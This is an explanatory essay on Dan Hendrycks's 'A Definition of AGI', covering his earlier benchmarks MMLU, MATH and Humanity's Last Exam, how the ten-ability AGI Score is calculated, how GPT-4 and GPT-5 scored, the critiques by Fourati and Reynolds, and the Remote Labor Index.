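# Dan Hendrycks's "A Definition of AGI" and his view of AI progress

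## Hendrycks's earlier benchmarks and why he proposed a definition

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. To measure how close a system comes to this, they score it on ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and speed, and add the results into an AGI Score from 0% to 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 57%.

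The first author, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. His 32 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised it for years. Hendrycks had spent much of the five years before the paper writing tests for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Models later did well on these tests, but their scores did not show how generally capable they were.

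Researchers call this kind of exam a benchmark. It is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Researchers give it to a model and compare the percentage it gets right with the scores of other models or people. Once all the leading models get nearly everything right, a one-point gap may be luck, and the benchmark no longer shows which model is better. This is called saturation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as frontier models quickly reaching near-perfect scores. Saturation usually happens somewhat below 100%, because large exams have mistakes in their answer keys. If a tenth of the key is wrong, a flawless model scores about 90%.

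### MMLU and MATH

Hendrycks was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he and his co-authors released MMLU (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*) in September 2020. It has almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to law and professional medicine. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and most models of the time did little better. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimated that human experts would score roughly 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and later models passed 90%. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, no longer considers a good MMLU score strong evidence of progress.

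MATH followed in March 2021. It consists of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, each with a worked solution. It was far harder for the models of the time, and the best scored under 7%. A computer science doctoral student who did not much like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubted that bigger models alone would close the gap if trends continued. In June 2022 Google's Minerva, a large model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text, scored 50.3%. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 94.8% on a sample of 500 of the problems.

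### Humanity's Last Exam

By then Hendrycks was already working on a harder benchmark. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* traces the idea to a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought that tests such as MMLU were too easy. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI ran the project jointly. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) released the benchmark in *Humanity's Last Exam*, with Hendrycks as one of the senior authors. Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) published a revised account in *Nature*, titled *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

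Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote them from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. The organisers offered co-authorship to anyone whose question was accepted, and paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Questions in other subjects can be very narrow. One is about how many paired tendons a small bone supports in hummingbirds, and another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Every question must have a short, checkable answer that a web search won't quickly find.

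A question also had to be too hard for the AI models of late 2024. Before a contributor could submit it, the organisers' system tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The system also tested text-only questions on two smaller or earlier versions of o1. All the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

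Human reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then gave each question one to three reviews, which its author used to improve it. In a second round, the organisers and expert reviewers chose which questions to approve. They published 2,500 questions and kept a separate set private to detect models that had merely learned the public ones.

The scores in the *Nature* paper start very low. The second column below shows the percentage of correct answers. The third measures overconfidence using calibration error, which is large when a model's stated confidence is far from its actual accuracy.

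| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Used to filter the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% | Yes |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73% | No |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | No |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | No |

For the first four models, the selection rule almost guarantees low scores. The exam contains only questions that these models had just failed, so a model that always gave the same answer to the same question would score close to zero. The few points they do earn come largely from random variation in their answers, which sometimes lets a model get a question right after missing it during filtering. The *Nature* paper says the low scores are "partially by design" and warns against reading much into small changes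 near zero. A 2.7% on HLE therefore does not mean that GPT-4o could answer 2.7% of hard academic questions in general. But the questions were also hard for models that were not used to select them. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out months after the exam was public, both did about as badly as o1.

### Wrong answers in the key

This kind of filtering also lets through questions with wrong answer keys more easily than sound ones, because a model that solves such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts involved a faulty key and nearly all of those passed. They would make up about 2,100 of the 13,000 remaining questions, or 16%. The organisers did not expect human reviewers to verify each solution in full, so review could not be relied on to catch all of these errors.

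In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI analysis to look for such mistakes. It found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading when compared with the published literature, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

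The organisers responded with their own, lower estimates. Before release, they had hired students from leading US universities to fully solve samples of 200 questions, and estimated from the results that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public set. After the outside audit, they commissioned a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions and arrived at about 18%. They attribute much of the gap with FutureHouse's 29% to procedure, since their 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. They argue that several reviewers and a reply from the question's author are necessary, because some answers rest on a decades-old paper or unpublished laboratory experience that one reviewer can easily miss. That is a fair point about method, but even the organisers' lower figure is significant in an exam where a few points then separated the leading models. They also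 paid outsiders to report errors, removed questions that were easy to look up, and announced a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit from the Chinese company Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions and confirmed only 668 without changes. It repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain because experts disagreed or none of those available had the right expertise. The 1,143 did not all have wrong answers, since many of the defects were in the worked solution that accompanies an answer. Model scores give a better idea of how many questions had faulty wording or a wrong answer. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on those faulty questions. If the whole gain comes from those questions, they make up roughly a quarter of the exam, which is closer to FutureHouse's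 estimate than to the organisers'.

### How fast the scores rose

In early 2025, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% on HLE by the end of the year. Models working without tools fell short of that. GPT-5 scored 25.3%, and Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Results with tools such as web search and code execution were closer to the forecast. xAI reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy in July, but only on the questions without images. The forecast does not appear in the *Nature* version of the paper.

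By late 2026 the leading models scored well over 50% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI drew from the original. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 64% for GPT-6 Astra, both without tools. These results are not directly comparable with those on the full exam, because the question sets differ and a cleaner answer key alone would raise scores. Both models answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but Claude Opus 5.5 got only 58% of the knowledge questions and GPT-6 Astra 50%, so they still fall short mostly on obscure facts.

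Less than two years after HLE came out, Artificial Analysis replaced it with HLE-Diamond in its overall ranking. The ranking's nine tests include neither MMLU nor MATH, according to Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### From exams to a definition

Phan and colleagues said from the start that a high score on HLE would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers and command of current scientific knowledge, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently or was AGI. They reasoned that HLE consists of structured academic problems, whereas research is open-ended and requires finding a problem first. They thought HLE might be the last academic exam that models needed, though far from the last benchmark. The *Nature* version keeps the warning about AGI and cites *A Definition of AGI* in support.

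A second reason for caution was that models that did well in expert exams kept failing at things most people find easy. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the AI systems of 2025 could solve only about half of the often simple tasks in their framework. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories. An exam like HLE cannot reveal that kind of gap, because each question is independent and does not require remembering anything from one day to the next.

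The unevenness had narrowed by late 2026 but had not disappeared. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google study whose title plays on Hendrycks's *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected 544 prompts that people find straightforward, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of the same task, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all the models tested, 73% of the remaining errors were in visual perception.

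How much such failures matter for AGI depends on what the term means, and people did not agree on that. OpenAI's charter, for example, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A model that remembered nothing from one day to the next could still meet that definition if it did the work. Others mean something closer to a human mind. People who use different definitions can agree on every benchmark result and still disagree about how far away AGI is. Hendrycks and his colleagues also complain that the term acts as "a constantly moving goalpost", because the criteria shift as AI masters tasks that people once thought required human intellect, from mathematics to art.

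"A Definition of AGI" compares AI with one kind of person, the well-educated adult, and checks each mental ability separately. It leaves economic value and physical skills to other work. It also excludes the combined knowledge of all educated people, which it calls a superhuman aggregate. This rules out most of HLE, which includes tasks such as reading Palmyrene that hardly any educated adult can do. The paper cites neither HLE nor MMLU, the two exams for which Hendrycks is best known, but it uses MATH and other datasets he helped create to set pass marks for particular abilities.

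## How the AGI Score is worked out, and what GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on humans, the only existing example of general intelligence. Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how to test each one. The definition uses their list of abilities, with some changes, and adapts many of their tests for AI.

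### The psychology behind the ten abilities

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, who relied on a statistical method called factor analysis. When many people take a range of tests, those who do well on one tend to do somewhat better on the rest, but some scores are more closely correlated than others. For example, someone who can repeat a long string of digits can usually repeat a long string of words too, but neither result predicts much about how well that person judges musical pitch. Factor analysis finds clusters of closely correlated scores, and psychologists interpret each cluster as an underlying ability.

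Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and in 1993 published a three-level map of human abilities. General intelligence is at the top, eight broad abilities such as memory and visual perception are in the middle, and more than 70 narrow ones are at the bottom. Cattell and Horn had a similar map but rejected the single general ability at the top. Kevin McGrew, who later became a co-author of "A Definition of AGI", combined the two maps in 1997, as the review *Giftedness* recounts. A later version has 16 broad abilities.

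McGrew writes in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023) that before Carroll, psychologists interpreted intelligence tests with a "duct-taped mash-up" of old theories, scattered findings and clinical lore. By the 2000s, almost all the major individually administered tests followed CHC theory, explicitly or implicitly. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence.

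"A Definition of AGI" reduces the broad abilities in CHC theory to ten, partly by merging them. Its "speed", for example, covers three CHC abilities: processing speed, reaction speed and, to a lesser extent, speed of movement. Hendrycks and his coauthors left out touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. The closest thing to a physical test is moving a computer mouse, and the AI may use a virtual one. They included generating pictures and short videos, although people mostly need tools for that, because they consider turning abstract ideas into new images a critical part of general intelligence in the modern era.

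The AGI Score also excludes specialised economic know-how. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and his co-authors object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical work.

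Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on other mental tests well, which could justify giving reasoning extra weight. The authors doubt that the same pattern necessarily holds for AI, and they chose equal weights to avoid taking a position on which abilities matter most. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. Critics have objected to both the equal weights and the use of CHC theory.

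### The scores

The table shows the points that each model earned out of 10 for each ability.

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history and culture | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, understanding documents, writing essays, finding typos | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 | 6 |
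| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems that learned routines alone cannot solve | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding text, sounds and images in mind and changing them | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from one session to later ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge quickly and without making things up | 4 | 4 | 0 |
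| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video, solving spatial puzzles | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, speaking naturally, following rhythm and music | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly, from reading to clicking a mouse | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **30** |

GPT-5's total was originally 58%, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, which introduced the paper, still has that figure. The paper's third version and the project website give 57%, which is the sum of the ten scores in the table. Many of the individual tests are worth a single point, so a one-point revision is close to the smallest possible.

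A score of 100% would mean AGI. "A Definition of AGI" describes this as the level of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. Many adults with a university degree would score lower, because full marks require competition-level algebra, multivariable calculus and a result in the top tenth of the population on a well-known reasoning test.

### How a model earns points

The definition is a list of tasks, and no computer program grades them all. For each task, Hendrycks and colleagues give a description and sample questions, and often a dataset with a pass mark. Anyone can put the questions to a model by hand, judge the answers and publish their own AGI Score. Graders can also use better tests as they appear. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to make the definition last longer than a fixed benchmark, but it also means two careful graders can reach different scores.

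"A Definition of AGI" usually treats passing a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, because any dataset covers only part of a skill. To earn the 2 points for common sense, a model must score above 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and above 80% on a set of simple moral judgements. A model that passes both can still lose the points if it fails other obvious questions.

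The rule is more lenient for much of general knowledge and mathematics, where a pass is enough if the model has not simply memorised the answers. Graders can check this by rewording questions or writing similar new ones. The science tests are Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take for college credit. The top grade is 5, which often puts a student in roughly the top fifth of those who take the exam. A 5 in physics, chemistry or biology earns 1 point, and a 5 in two of them earns the full 2. A third subject adds nothing, since the aim is to show appreciable knowledge of science, not of every subject. In algebra, a score above 90% on the relevant part of Hendrycks's MATH benchmark earns 2 points.

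Some of the pass marks are much harder to reach. Four points depend on how often a model makes things up, or "hallucinates", on SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions from OpenAI that the model must answer without searching the web. A model earns all 4 points if its hallucination rate is below 5%, and none otherwise. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). Adam Khoja co-wrote the AGI paper with Hendrycks, who also helped draft the article. A model that reduced the rate to 6% would be far more reliable than GPT-5 but would still earn none of the 4 points.

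The 2 points for visual reasoning work in a similar way. A model must score above 80% on each of five datasets, which include mental rotation, reading charts and telling the time from a clock face. One of the five is SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. On part of it, Khoja and Hiscott report 43.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) and 70.8% for GPT-5 (August 2025), compared with a human average of 88.9%. GPT-5 had closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and people, yet it earned nothing for visual reasoning. The AGI Score can therefore stay the same while models improve, then jump when one crosses a pass mark.

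Speed tests compare a model's time, including any time it spends "thinking", with that of the average well-educated adult. GPT-5 is much faster than people at reading, writing and arithmetic, which earned it 3 points. It got none for the other seven tests, which include reacting to a signal and spotting a difference between two pictures, partly because it sometimes reasons at length about tasks that need hardly any thought.

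Long-term memory storage has the most demanding procedure. The grader gives the model something to remember, such as a phone number, a new 3,000-word story or an invented cipher. The model then goes through 48 hours' worth of other experience, or a week's worth for some tasks. The grader then asks about the material in a new session with external tools switched off. Otherwise the model could reread the original text in its context window, the material it can take into account at once, and the grader would be testing working memory. For a list of 10 to 20 words, the model must recall at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it gives must have been on the list. Other tests check habits, such as whether the model still uses the Oxford comma without a reminder a week after a user told it to.

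### How GPT-5 got 7 out of 10 for reasoning

On-the-spot reasoning has five parts. GPT-5 earned both points for deduction, which requires 86% on a set of logic puzzles, roughly the human level. It also earned both points for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe. In one sample question, a shopper picks up a can of crisps with mould inside, and the model must say whether the shopper is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 earned the single point for planning, which requires at least 90% on two datasets, one about arranging trips and meetings and the other about stacking blocks.

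It did not earn the point for adaptation. The test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to measure how flexibly people think. The player sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning, and the player has to notice and find the new one. To pass, a model must make fewer than 15 errors.

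The remaining 4 points are for induction, or discovering a rule from examples. The authors test this with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which a grid of shapes follows a pattern and one piece is missing. They wrote or collected two private sets, so that models could not have seen the answers, and present each set both as pictures and as verbal descriptions. Each format is worth 2 points. For each, the authors work out how the model compares with people on the two sets and average the two percentiles:

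- below the 50th percentile, the model gets 0 points;
- from the 50th up to the 90th, it gets 1;
- at the 90th or above, it gets 2.

Suppose a model reaches the 96th percentile on one verbal set and the 86th on the other. Its average is the 91st percentile, which earns 2 points. If it reaches the 30th and 40th percentiles with pictures, its average is the 35th and it earns no more points.

GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points, and its result probably looked much like this example. Khoja and Hiscott report that models did worse than most people on the picture version of Raven's matrices, while the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on the same problems in words and beat most people. They conclude that the models' main difficulty was seeing the puzzles, not reasoning about them. They also cite an engineer's experiment with ARC-AGI, another set of visual puzzles. Models did much worse when the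 grids were enlarged, even though the logic was the same and a person would hardly notice the difference.

### Where the 30-point gain came from

Reasoning was the largest single source of GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4. Another 10 points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because "A Definition of AGI" assessed it as a text-only model. The 2 points gained in working memory also came from tests that involve images or combine several kinds of input. A text-only model could not have earned any of these 12 points, which make up two-fifths of the gain. The other 18 came from reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and general knowledge.

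Part of the rise from GPT-4's 27% to GPT-5's 57% comes from new abilities to process images and sound, so the rise doesn't show that GPT-5 is twice as intelligent. Hendrycks and his co-authors count seeing and hearing as part of human cognition, which makes these new abilities progress towards AGI by their definition, but a different kind of progress from solving harder problems.

A bigger context window also helped GPT-5 get full marks in reading and writing, where GPT-4 had lost points because its small window made it struggle with long documents. The bigger window didn't raise the score for working memory in text, because those tests use only short lists and GPT-4 already had full marks.

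By 2025, language models also had few points left to gain in their strongest areas. GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for everything else. Mathematics is capped at 10 points, which GPT-5 already had, so a successor that proved new theorems would score no higher there.

### Jagged profiles and capability contortions

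Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of profile "jagged". They attribute the high scores to vast amounts of training data, which help most with knowledge, language and mathematics. The low scores are in what they consider more basic mental abilities. They describe long-term memory storage as "perhaps the most significant bottleneck", and the Center for AI Safety newsletter more firmly calls it the critical one.

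A model's internal settings, or weights, stay fixed once training ends. It can use new information while that information is in its context window, but the next session starts without it. "A Definition of AGI" compares this to amnesia. Even a clever human assistant would be of limited use if they had to relearn the same job every morning.

Developers work around the problem by putting an entire codebase or a long record of earlier work into the context window, so that the model appears to remember it. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this a "capability contortion", which means using a strong ability to cover for a missing one. They argue that it is slow and expensive, that it can overload the model's attention, and that it will not work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it learns might be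 a real solution.

Web search is their other main example. A model that looks facts up is less likely to invent them, which makes its own recall seem more reliable than it is. Search is also a poor substitute for memory of private experience, such as what a particular user wanted last month. Graders must therefore switch off search when testing for hallucination and long-term memory. They may leave it on for questions about current affairs, since no one could expect a model to know about events after its training.

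The authors worry that people who mistake these workarounds for general ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive. Their own total can mislead in a similar way, because adding up ten scores lets strong areas make up for weak ones. They compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. A model could reach 90% while scoring zero on memory storage, and they say it would still be severely limited. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores, which they call the cognitive profile, alongside the total.

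## Where critics and authors disagree about the score

### Can strong abilities make up for a missing one?

Hendrycks and his co-authors concede that a model could score 90% with no long-term memory and still be severely limited. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a total which allows this is the wrong measure of generality. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a severe gap in one ability holds back the others. Hendrycks and his co-authors make the same point when they compare the mind to an engine, yet they add up the scores as if ten points for mathematics could replace ten points for memory.

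Fourati's alternative uses the generalised mean, a family of averages that includes the ordinary one:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of abilities, s_i is the percentage score on each one, and p controls how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. At p = 0.5 it is the square of the average square root, so a model that scores 100% on one of two abilities and 0% on the other gets 25% instead of 50%. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. A single zero then makes the result zero, as it does for every negative p.

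No value of p is obviously right, so Fourati calculates the score for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. The table compares the published figures for GPT-5 with an exact calculation from its current profile.

| Value of p | Exact result | Fourati's published figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 57% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
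| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 22% | 24% |

In the exact version, GPT-5 averages about 44% over the positive values of p and zero over the rest, which gives 22% overall. The published figures are higher partly because Fourati used the earlier profile, which added up to 58%. Fourati also replaced each zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. The tenth root of a millionth is about a quarter, so at p = 0 the missing memory multiplies GPT-5's result by a quarter instead of by zero. A floor of a thousandth would have raised that result from 16% to about 31%. The choice of floor has little effect on the final average, though, and 22% supports Fourati's argument as well as 24% does.

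A more serious problem is that Fourati's average is very sensitive to small changes near zero. If GPT-5 passed only the one-point memory test of recalling a short text such as a phone number, its AGI Score would rise from 57% to 58%, but Fourati's average would jump from 22% to about 48%, even though remembering phone numbers would not make the model twice as general. Fourati simulates raising memory from 0% to 30% and presents the large gain as evidence that improving the weakest ability is worthwhile, but most of that gain would come from the first point.

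Fourati also points out that the stricter scores are close to results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, depending on the version. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, compared with 7% on Fourati's measure. This is weak evidence, because a test's designers decide how hard it is, and almost any percentage will be close to a result on some test. GPT-5's 25% on Humanity's Last Exam is an even closer match, but that exam's questions were chosen because AI models got them wrong.

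Still, Fourati's measure does catch the case that worries Hendrycks and his coauthors. A model with full marks in nine abilities and no memory would score 90% on their measure and about 36% on Fourati's. "A Definition of AGI" addresses this by publishing all ten scores, which shows the same gap without anyone having to choose a value of p.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. Reynolds thinks a zero for memory should count as a worse failure than a zero for speed, because a system that retains nothing can't build on experience, while a slow one can still learn and reason over time. Reynolds would instead give more weight to abilities that are more central to intelligence, judged mainly by how closely each one correlates with general intelligence in people.

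Reynolds's example weights work against this argument. They give reasoning 14% and speed 6%, but they lower memory storage from 10% to 7%. With these weights, GPT-5 would score 64%, and a model with no memory storage could reach 93%. Reynolds calls the weights a starting point and recommends reporting a range of scores alongside the equal-weight total.

Reynolds also criticises one-off testing and suggests three measures of stability:

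- how much newly taught material a model still knows after one, three and seven days;
- whether it makes fewer mistakes over several attempts with feedback;
- whether its pattern of strengths and weaknesses holds up when the test conditions change.

The first resembles the memory tests that Hendrycks and his co-authors already use. The second would add something new, since almost nothing in the AGI Score measures whether a model learns from its mistakes. The card-sorting test, worth one point, comes closest.

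### Do human abilities describe AI?

Reynolds's weights and the list of abilities both come mostly from data about people. Language models learn very differently, so their abilities may not fall into the same groups.

Psychologists disagree about CHC theory's list of broad abilities even for people. "A Definition of AGI" cites two 2019 critiques of the theory, one by Wasserman and one by Canivez and Youngstrom. Canivez and Youngstrom argue that general intelligence accounts for most of the differences in people's test results, and that the broad abilities explain little beyond that. This objection may matter less for AI. Separate scores add little when they rise and fall together, but GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, so a single score would leave out far more about GPT-5 than about most people.

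How the list divides abilities matters more. As Reynolds notes, the AGI Score counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities, while CHC theory has a broad ability that covers both. If they were one ability, GPT-5 would score 20% on it and 61% overall. GPT-5 itself would be the same, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54% because no ability would be at zero. Fourati's result therefore depends heavily on a choice about categories that psychologists made for people.

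Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared the results of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, much as people do. But all of these abilities improve when developers train larger models on more text, so differences in scale alone could produce the correlation. The tests also left out long-term memory storage, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero despite their very different results in mathematics and reasoning. The study supports the idea of a general ability in text tasks, but it doesn't show that all ten abilities correlate in AI.

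Hendrycks and his co-authors accept part of this objection, which is why they chose equal weights. Reynolds replies that equal weighting isn't neutral, since it amounts to claiming that every ability matters equally. Reynolds's weights raise GPT-5's score by only 7 points, while replacing the ordinary average with Fourati's lowers it by about 35.

A test also may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a century of use has made human intelligence tests repeatable, but this does not make them valid for AI.

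A related debate concerns Centaur, a language model that researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychology experiments and proposed as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary language models background information about one of the experiments, without any special training. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that matching human behaviour is poor evidence of thinking in a human way, and they call inferring one from the other the "ascription fallacy".

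The definition of AGI can withstand this criticism because it requires a model to match human proficiency, not to use the same mechanisms. But Hendrycks and his co-authors also say that they test for the underlying abilities people have, rather than strategies that make up for missing ones. A correct answer alone can't establish this stronger claim. For example, their reasoning test uses Raven's puzzles, and Khoja and Hiscott concluded that models did badly on the picture version mainly because of poor vision, not poor reasoning. The AGI Score allows for this by counting the picture and word versions separately, but few of its other tests have a comparable check.

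### Should notes and long contexts count as memory?

Hendrycks and his co-authors regard a long context window as a capability contortion rather than long-term memory. The opposing view is that people use complete products, not bare models. If an assistant saves notes about a client and reliably reads them before each meeting, the client gets the same service as if the information were stored in the model's weights. People rely on notebooks and calendars too. On this view, GPT-5's zero for memory is a poor guide to how useful a product built on it would be.

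The authors reply that such workarounds break down on long tasks. This is a prediction about performance, so an experiment could test it. Reynolds accepts that tools can extend a real ability and proposes a way to tell when they are hiding a missing one. A tester would run the same tasks three times, first with all the usual tools, then with damaged or restricted ones, and finally with none. In the second run, the tester might corrupt 30% of a database or cut the context window to a fifth of its normal size.

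In an example Reynolds invented, one system scores 80% with its tools, 70% when they are damaged and 65% without them. A second system scores 80%, 45% and 20% under the same conditions. The tools improve an ability the first system already has, while the second system depends on them almost completely. Reynolds suggests accepting a drop of less than 20 percentage points at each step and treating a drop of more than 30 as a sign of dependence, but gives no evidence for these limits.

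This experiment would show how well a system works when its tools fail, which matters to anyone who relies on it. It would not settle whether notes count as memory, because an assistant whose notes are always available never has to work without them, and a person might also do badly at work after losing every file. Whether notes should count depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a product should test it with its notes, but someone who wants to know whether the model itself can learn should take them away.

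"A Definition of AGI" bans external tools, such as internet search, from its memory tests. A grader still has to decide whether a notebook built into a chatbot is external. If it isn't, a model could earn a point for using the notebook to remember that a user likes the Oxford comma.

Human graders make many decisions like this one. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that some of their tests are more precise than others, and they leave readers to judge whether a grader's total is reasonable. Small differences are therefore hard to interpret, because a three-point gap between two totals could reflect a better model or a more generous grader. Neither Hendrycks and his co-authors nor their critics report how closely independent graders agree.

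Aguilera Briones rates the definition highly for testability but considers it only partly stable over time, because the people who apply it can still change the tests, the weights and the rules about memory. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that these ratings are one person's judgement.

### Does the score miss agency and useful work?

A model that acts only when asked a question could, in principle, score 100%. Planning is worth one point out of 100, and no test requires a model to choose its own goals or run a project for a month. Many people would hesitate to call such a system generally intelligent, and employers might find little use for it.

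Aguilera Briones compares five definitions of AGI, asking whether independent judges could use each one to decide if AGI has arrived. The definition based on human abilities does well on breadth and names a clear standard of comparison, the well-educated adult. It does less well on autonomy, because Hendrycks and his co-authors don't say whether AGI must set its own goals or only answer questions. Aguilera Briones would accept a definition that explicitly said answering questions was enough, so one added sentence could fix the problem.

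Hendrycks and his coauthors write that their definition is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they warn that the AGI Score does not directly predict automation. "A Definition of AGI" also has separate terms for systems that act on their own. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and "Recursive AI" can do all the research needed to build better AI without human help. They think some of these systems could arrive before AGI.

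Hendrycks has also helped to measure useful work directly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), with Hendrycks as last author, describes a benchmark of paid freelance work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in October 2025, the same month as the AGI paper. The benchmark consists of 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

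For each project, an AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to produce the finished work. Human judges compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Agents can use tools freely, so the index measures the model and its tools together, while the AGI Score is meant to measure the model's own abilities.

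United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports that in the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%, or about four of the 240. GPT-5's AGI Score was 57%.

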